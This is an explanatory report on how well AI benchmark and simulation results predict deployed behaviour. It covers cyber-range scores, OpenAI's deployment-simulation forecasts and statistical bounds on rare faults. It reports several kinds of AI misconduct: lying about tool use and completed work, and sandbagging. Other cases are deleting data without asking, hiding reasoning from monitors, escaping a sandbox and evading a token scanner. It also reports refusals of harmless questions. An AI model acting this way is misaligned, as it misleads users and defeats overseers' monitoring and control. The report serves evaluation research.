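Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs. Its single-try accuracy is 83%. If four of the six runs are picked at random, the chance that at least one is correct is 100%, and the chance that all four are correct is 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues applied the stricter all-correct standard to families of four versions of a question, so a model had to get all 16 answers right, four for each version.

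| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when every answer had to be right. Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for about four of those 29 points.

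Multiplying the single-try rate by itself can underestimate consistency. For Opus 5.5, 0.912 to the sixteenth power is 23%, but the measured figure was 63% because its errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. One run per question is enough to reveal the first kind of failure if the question is in the test, but finding the second kind takes repeated runs.

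These percentages do not apply directly to agents at work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, gave the models no tools and asked for a single reply. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. People also made mistakes. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and the researchers did not test whether the same person would be right every time.

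How reliable an agent must be depends on who is using it. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to be right every time, so a high average score can mislead, while an attacker may need only one success. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of its first 10 attempts. If 30% were its true success rate and attempts were independent, it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but less than a 1% chance of succeeding in all of four attempts.

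### Cyber ranges and real attacks

No published study has tested the same agent both on a cyber range and against comparable real organisations, and attacking those organisations without their consent would be illegal. The nearest substitute is to compare when test results and reports of attacks appeared. Versions of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's ranges by about May 2026. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months.

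On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since the warning, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. A forecast for the summer based on success on the ranges would have predicted too many attacks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on November 24. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. Attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but the NCSC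 found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and the AI agents' tools provided no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

This was a different danger from the one the ranges measure. A range tests whether one agent can complete a long attack. The ranges have no defenders, so this is easier than in a well-run company, where an alarm might end the attack at the third step. But most of the harm the NCSC describes did not require defeating a well-run company. An attacker with a cheap agent can try thousands of organisations and break into the few that have neglected basic security. If the chance of success were 1% per organisation, 20 test runs would probably show no successes, but attempts on 10,000 organisations would produce about 100 break-ins.

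People can also make an agent more dangerous than its solo score suggests. An agent that stops after 20 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has not completed the range, but a criminal could take over at that point, or give the agent a stolen password at the start. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks seen by the NCSC gave intruders a foothold for later activity by agents or people. A test that counts only complete solo attacks would miss the agent's contribution to attacks like these.

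Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so he expects attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. A cyber range with automated defenders might therefore understate the risk if its defenders were better equipped than those in most organisations.

The NCSC's report is weak evidence about the accuracy of any particular score, because it gives no number for the rise and the agency learns only of attacks that someone detects. Counts of serious incidents may not show the change either. Earlier in 2026, The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the rate had been roughly steady since the previous October, with most cases traced to foreign governments. A large increase in low-effort attacks on poorly protected organisations could leave that rate almost unchanged. The attackers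 also often used open models, not the ones that had set records on the ranges.

Attacks using the strongest models may therefore still be to come. In December, the NCSC warned in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Because attackers used cheaper tools during the autumn rise, it doesn't set an upper limit on what they could do with better ones.

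### Loss of control has no outcome to check

Evidence about loss of control is harder to test than any of this. Uuk and colleagues rated the external validity of 19 studies and found it high in none. They gave 25 ratings because some studies covered more than one property. Of these, 24 were "proceed with caution" and one was "insufficient", given to a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

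The adapted framework also includes criterion validity, which is agreement with an established measure of the same thing. This had to be left out because no such measure exists for these properties. A biologist can count the people who produced a virus, and a maintainer can reject a change, but nobody has a comparable record of agents permanently escaping human control.

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the studies, not how likely loss of control is. The rating also depends on the raters' standards. They calculate that stricter raters would have judged the evidence merely speculative for six of the eight properties they examined.

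Only one study supported a strong conclusion, and it was negative. The study found that the models it tested lacked situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about themselves and their circumstances. GPT-5.2, a later model, correctly labelled almost every test run as a test when asked. This does not refute the study, because recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness and being asked makes it easier. But it shows that a careful negative result can soon stop applying to the models in use.

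### When scores were too high and when they were too low

Scores overpredicted results when a useful outcome also depended on a person's skill or judgement, as it did for beginners in the laboratory, experienced developers in early 2025 and code that maintainers had to accept. The maintainer study is the strongest of these comparisons because both graders judged the same work. Scores also overpredicted results for users who needed every run to succeed. Scores on the ranges probably overstated what a single agent could do to a well-defended network.

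Scores underpredicted harm when attempts were easy to make and the attacker could choose the weakest target or take over from the agent partway through. They were also poor predictors of how later models would perform. Most of the cases in which benchmarks overpredicted performance involve models from 2025, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. A correction factor based on the 2025 studies could therefore make a current model look less useful, or less dangerous, than it is.

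## Can misbehaviour rates be forecast before release?

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave, then checks the forecast after release. Its method, deployment simulation, has the unreleased model reply to real conversations that people had with an older one. With these checks, OpenAI has begun to build a record of past prediction errors, like the one used to set some of the Shuttle's tolerances.

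### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Call the new model *X* and the model already in use *Y*. The procedure that Williams and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have *X* write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
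3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. Those rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with *X* and compare the results.

If someone had spent three messages working on a budget with *Y* and then asked for a total, *X* would be given the whole exchange, including *Y*'s replies, and would answer only the last message. The rate of a fault when *X* continues conversations taken from *Y* is written *r*(*X* → *Y*) and corresponds to *T*, the rate in the test. The rate of the same fault once people are using *X* is written *r*(*X*) and corresponds to *D*, the rate in deployment.

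The sample has the same mix of homework, code and small talk as real use, so evaluators do not have to guess which situations will cause trouble. The model also gets few hints that it is being tested, and GPT-5.2 labelled replays and real conversations as tests at about the same rate. The main simplification is that the new model writes only one reply, so the simulation leaves out any change in how people respond to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

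They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply. It also read the chain of thought for the second group.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate, so agreement between them does not show that either is correct. If the grader misses half of all lies, a forecast of 50 lies per 100,000 replies could match the measured rate when the true rate is 100.

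### The test on four deployments

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample left out business customers and developers who connect their own software to the models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and scoring rules on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main GPT-5.4 results use these later forecasts, which the team made after the model was already in use.

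The team compared the simulation with two forecasting methods that take fewer resources. One was to use Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. The set covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, and OpenAI already used it in its safety reports. The other was to assume that each fault would be as common as in the previous model.

Across those nine categories and three changes of model, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all tracked categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large.

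Part of the simulation's lead over the difficult prompts comes from one category, extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict any change. This accounts for three of the difficult prompts' six misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight and the prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

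The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 6.7 or 15. Across 60 pairs of category and model, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is weak evidence of an accurate forecast, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will have a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

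The audit for unknown faults has been tested on only one fault, "calculator hacking", which GPT-5.1 introduced. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues report that their audit, run retrospectively on a simulated deployment, would have found the fault before release. It was the only significant new fault they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic from those months, and it was common, so the result is encouraging but shows little about how well the audit would find rarer or subtler faults.

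### When assuming no change was as good

The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies from Williams and colleagues.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
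| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but calculator hacking tripled too, so that forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

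To compare forecasts formally, they used a score that measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is true. If a forecast gives a fault the probability *p*, and graders find it in *K* of *N* replies, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)],

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a one-sided test). A few common faults dominate this average. The gain from lying about tools and the loss from fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of what remained.

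The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the misbehaviour rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a fixed bias in their simulation, which adds error even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

A developer can't take full advantage of this, because nobody knows before release which categories will change, and the forecast is an imperfect guide. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, but only five of them got the direction of change right. Comparing simulations of the old and new models is safer, because a bias that affects both will largely cancel. The 92% figure comes from such comparisons.

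Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. They covered calculator hacking, extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts and claims of real-world experience. One release is not enough to establish a pattern, but a developer who treated these forecasts as unbiased would have been too optimistic about these five behaviours.

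The evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than difficult prompts is fairly weak too. The simulation's errors were smaller in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). But after seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse, so it does not treat this result as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before release gave a *p*-value of 0.13.

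### Unfaithful surroundings and changed inputs

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people ask GPT-5.4 for different things than they asked GPT-5.2. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, evaluators can separate these causes by running one more simulation, in which GPT-5.4 continues its own real conversations. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

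*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first bracket measures the effect of changed inputs, because only the source of the conversations differs and the model and simulation stay the same. The second measures how unfaithful the simulated surroundings are, because it compares simulated with real use of the same model. The two errors can offset each other. If changed inputs make a forecast 1.5 times too high and the surroundings make it three times too low, the forecast is half the true rate, and correcting only the inputs would lower it to a third.

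The surroundings caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with perfectly faithful surroundings, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the surroundings must account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since fixed. This is plausible because calculator hacking depends on how a model uses its browser, but only later forecasts can confirm it.

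This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what people will ask. But the error from changed inputs may be larger for other releases, because all four models belong to one series and served the same product. If a new model can control a user's computer, people will make requests that appear in no old conversation, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after such a change.

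For a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get a broad mix, but they now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

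### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A coding agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. The agent reads and edits files, runs programs and contacts other computers, and those files and computers have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would risk the harm that the evaluators are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, as ToolEmu does, but gave that model far more material to draw on than ToolEmu does.

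The simulator has access to the record of the original job, so if the new agent runs the same command as the old one, it gets the same result, including any dropped connection or failed service. Those failures are worth reproducing because unexpected tool errors often provoke misbehaviour. The simulator can also run commands in a container that holds the code as it was at the time. For anything else, it can look up how similar tools responded in other jobs, or read from network services without changing them.

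The team tested this on about 120,000 coding jobs by OpenAI employees. With the aids, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulation for the real run in 49.5% of cases, up from 11.6% without them. Each aid helped by itself, and combining them helped more.

A better judge might still find a difference, but the team improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the test was harder than a single comparison with an untrained judge. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulation won about 42% of the time. The judge may have improved, or the newer agents may have taken paths that were harder to simulate. The record of the original job is least useful when a new agent does something the old one never tried, which is the behaviour evaluators most want to see.

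A more direct check is to compare misbehaviour rates in simulation with known rates from real use. OpenAI did this by having GPT-5.4 repeat its own past coding jobs with simulated tools, and the two rates matched to just within the margin of error. Because the model and the jobs were the same in both cases, this tested the simulated environment but not whether the method can forecast how a new model will behave on new jobs.

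A simulation can also have too few tool failures and unexpected changes. A commenter on a forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that models mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this is probably why such remarks were slightly rarer in simulated chats than in real ones. If so, those simulations may also have understated any misbehaviour that tool failures provoke.

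### A version for outside auditors

Only developers have recent private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

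Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use WildChat to learn roughly which faults are common, but would often be wrong about whether a new model is an improvement.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give more detail on five OpenAI models. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predate this fault. But the correlation between WildChat's rates and real ones was 0.65, and the errors in 95% of the forecasts ranged up to a factor of about 11.

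The forecasts were worst for the six faults most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these faults as for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, unless they used different kinds of average. The weakness is unsurprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had one or two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

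Outside auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to compare the model's reply to the user with its chain of thought.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Anthropic researchers had also scored 11 of these models with Petri, the auditing tool that invents high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

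One reading is that everyday faults predict serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may itself reflect ordinary problems such as poor refusals and invented facts. They note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A different judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in some of its releases. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, many of the misbehaviours in the GPT-5.6 system card appeared in these simulations. For ChatGPT, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted that Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. It used a lenient statistical threshold, so about one in ten categories with no real change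 would seem to have changed by chance.

The card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because it had changed its simulation too much after making them. OpenAI says it will prioritise making that comparison possible in future. A developer can improve its simulation and still check old forecasts by keeping the old graders and measurement software running until the results are in.

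For coding work inside OpenAI, the simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company found an increase of similar size. This is the best sign so far that the method works for agents, but the prediction was only partly a forecast, because some of the replayed jobs came from an earlier version of Sol that employees were already using.

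In September 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is plausibly between about 30% and 69%, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain Astra's lower flag rate in this simulation. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

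Whether Astra would behave as well in real use is less certain. Its chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original jobs, which several models had carried out. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check misses any awareness a model doesn't write down. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, which could hide both awareness and misbehaviour from the monitor. OpenAI considers the judge's difficulty in telling simulated runs from real ones better evidence of realism.

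Deployment simulation is not yet routine for every release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, has no section on it. In the card's tests with simulated, adversarial users, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. Replaying ordinary conversations might have shown beforehand whether the decline was likely to affect many people.

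Misbehaviour is harder to forecast in long-running agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post its results to a public website, whereas earlier models had given up. In another, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. A replay that begins with an older model's history and covers only the last turn may never reach the point where a new agent's persistence becomes dangerous.

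OpenAI built the simulation, supplied the private data and chose the graders, and nobody outside the company can repeat the main test. In November 2026, however, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week review in which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well its internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting credit for a task by exploiting how it is scored).

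## How can the remaining gap be bounded?

OpenAI could measure its forecast errors only after release, and only for faults frequent enough to be counted. Before release, an evaluator needs an upper limit on *D* − *T*, the rate in deployment minus the rate in the test, to decide whether the release is safe. Test results alone can't provide that limit, and some algebra shows why and what else is needed.

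### An inequality for the gap

Take a behaviour that either occurs in a run or does not. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of test runs that start from input *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the share of deployment runs that do. On input *x*, the behaviour has probability *t*(*x*) in the sandbox and *d*(*x*) in deployment. The two overall rates are

*T* = Σ *P*(*x*) *t*(*x*) and *D* = Σ *Q*(*x*) *d*(*x*).

Adding and subtracting Σ *Q*(*x*) *t*(*x*) splits the gap into an effect of different inputs and an effect of different surroundings:

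*D* − *T* = Σ [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)] *t*(*x*) + Σ *Q*(*x*) [*d*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)].

Since *t*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, the input effect is largest if the agent always misbehaves on inputs that are more common in deployment and never on the others. It then equals the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs, TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|. Therefore

|*D* − *T*| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*) + Σ *Q*(*x*) |*d*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)|.

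"Surroundings" here means everything except the input, including tools, permissions, other people, the scaffold and the exact model version. Evaluation awareness counts as an effect of the surroundings if the model can tell from them that it is being tested. The grader must be the same in evaluation and deployment.

Suppose requests to delete files make up 1% of a test and 2% of deployment, and all other requests keep their relative proportions. The distance is then 0.01, which allows up to 1,000 extra cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 runs, even if the surroundings are identical. That is about three times the rate of the most common fault that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4, so the limit is too loose to be useful for rare faults.

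An evaluator can tighten the limit by showing that the agent rarely misbehaves on any input. If *t*(*x*) never exceeds 1%, the input effect is at most 1% of the distance, or 10 cases per 100,000 in this example. But the 1% cap has to hold even for inputs the test never included.

The distance is also hard to measure. If a classifier correctly identifies the source of 51% of inputs drawn equally from testing and deployment, the distance is at least 0.02. Accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the distance is zero, because a better classifier might find a difference.

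Test data can't reveal the effect of the surroundings. An agent that always obeys a rule against reading private files and one that obeys it only when the files are fake could have identical test records, even though *d*(*x*) is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. To limit this part of the gap, evaluators need observations from deployment or an argument about what causes the behaviour. Williams and colleagues could separate input errors from errors in the simulated surroundings only because they had real GPT-5.4 conversations for comparison.

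### How rare a fault can a clean test rule out?

Even if the sandbox matched deployment perfectly, the number of runs would limit what evaluators can learn. If a fault has probability *p* in each run and runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. A thousand runs without the fault therefore give an upper limit of about 0.3%, and it takes about three million to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

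Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If an evaluator runs 10 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent either always or never commits the fault in a given scenario, the 1,000 runs provide only 10 independent observations. The upper limit is then about 26%, not 0.3%.

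Someone also has to notice the fault. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. To test this, it audited a sample of about 700,000 real replies. It assumed that the audit would find any new fault that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. A fault at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.

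The audit found no new faults. Its upper limit for any one fault is nearly seven times higher than the same sample would have given with a detector that never missed a case. That limit also depends on the audit's assumed sensitivity, which the team has tested on only one known fault.

### Sampling more where the danger is

Evaluators can find rare faults with fewer runs by concentrating on the situations most likely to produce them, then correcting for that choice. In stratified sampling, they divide inputs into groups, or strata, and test some groups more heavily than others. If group *h* makes up a share *W*<sub>h</sub> of deployment and the fault occurs in *k*<sub>h</sub> of *n*<sub>h</sub> test runs, the estimated overall rate is

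Σ *W*<sub>h</sub> *k*<sub>h</sub> / *n*<sub>h</sub>.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives an agent access to a company's payroll, and the agent makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 such conversations. The overall rate of these errors is one in a million. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 100 with payroll access and would probably contain no such errors. If evaluators instead sampled 50,000 payroll conversations and 50,000 others, they would expect about 50. Multiplying 50/50,000 by the payroll share of 1/1,000 gives the correct overall rate.

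This works only if evaluators know how common each group will be and have put the dangerous cases in the right group. In the example, 50,000 clean runs on the other conversations are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 60 per million, which is 60 times the estimate for payroll errors. The low overall figure therefore depends on assuming that the other conversations are much safer than those runs can show. Reweighting also can't add requests that no old conversation contains.

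A fault can also be rare because the model seldom gives a bad reply to a particular request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get past their safety training. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 replies were randomly sampled per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%.

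To avoid so many attempts, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They steered each model's activations to create an unsafe version, generated replies with that version, and gave each harmful reply the weight

(probability that the original model writes it) / (probability that the unsafe version writes it).

The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the original model would respond harmfully. The results matched those of brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Five hundred replies were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

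The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful reply the original could. Mixing in some of the original model's probabilities guarantees this in theory, but a small sample can still miss an unusual kind of harm. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and long outputs make the weights unstable. If the unsafe version is 1% more likely than the original to choose each token of a 1,000-token reply, that reply gets a weight of about 1/21,000. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by switching back to the original model after the first part of the reply. An agent that works for hours would be much harder to handle this way.

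An accurate estimate of the probability of a harmful reply to one request may not hold for a similar request. In some cases, harmless rewording changed that probability by several powers of ten.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from requests that evaluators have not tried. The method starts with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it makes the model show the unwanted behaviour. A request with a probability of one in 10,000 will usually look safe in a test, but the probability shows how close it came to causing a failure.

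Let *w*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. It is roughly the risk from the worst of *n* requests. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under certain conditions

−log *w*(*n*) = *c n*<sup>−β</sup>,

where evaluators estimate *c* and β from the test. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

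Jones and colleagues fitted this curve to the 10 highest values among 100 to 1,000 requests for information about dangerous substances, then used it to predict the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

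The forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, so the input effect in the inequality is zero. Attackers can break this assumption by changing their requests in response to the model. The forecasts also assume that the 10 worst requests already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

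Later methods relax only some requirements. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It generates prompts from random numbers, keeps those with the most severe results, and searches near them for worse ones. If three rounds each keep the worst 10% of prompts, and 20% of the last group crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability that a randomly generated prompt crosses it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

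They tested this on excessively long and repetitive replies, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. Such behaviour comes in degrees, so increasingly bad results can guide the search. There would be no such results to guide it if an agent behaved perfectly until it did something disastrous. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

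### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

None of these methods measures the effect of the surroundings. Evaluators can estimate it by running some tasks both in the sandbox and for real. They then add the average difference between the paired results to the rate from the full set of simulated trials:

estimated *D* = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result).

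Suppose an agent fails 20% of 100,000 simulated tasks. Evaluators choose 200 deployment tasks at random and run each in both settings. The agent fails eight only in reality and two only in the simulation, and the other 190 have the same result in both. The net difference of six failures in 200 tasks adds 3 percentage points to the simulated rate, so the estimated failure rate is 23%, give or take about 3 points. The 200 real trials alone would have given a margin of nearly 6 points.

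The simulation helps because it usually agrees with reality. The paired tasks must also be representative of deployment, and the real trials must be made safe. The method helps little with rare faults. Even if all 200 pairs agree, a fault that appears only in reality could still have a rate of up to 1.5%.

Robotics researchers already run paired trials. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes SIMPLER, a method that compares robot control programs on matching real and simulated tasks. It can show whether a simulator ranks the programs correctly on those tasks. Showing that a robot is safe around people or under attack would need separate tests.

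### Elicitation margins

For a dangerous capability, evaluators must also consider how much more people will get out of the model after release. They allow for this with an elicitation margin, the distance they require between the measured score and the score at which the capability becomes dangerous. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours. With a fourfold margin, the developer would add those safeguards once the model can complete 10-hour tasks in testing.

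Past gains give a rough idea of how large the margin should be. For instance, the larger token budget in AISI's hacking tests lengthened the leading models' estimated horizon about sevenfold, which alone would exceed the margin in the example. Better scaffolds have also raised scores, but evaluators can't just multiply the two gains, because a model with a better scaffold may need fewer tokens and so benefit less from a larger budget.

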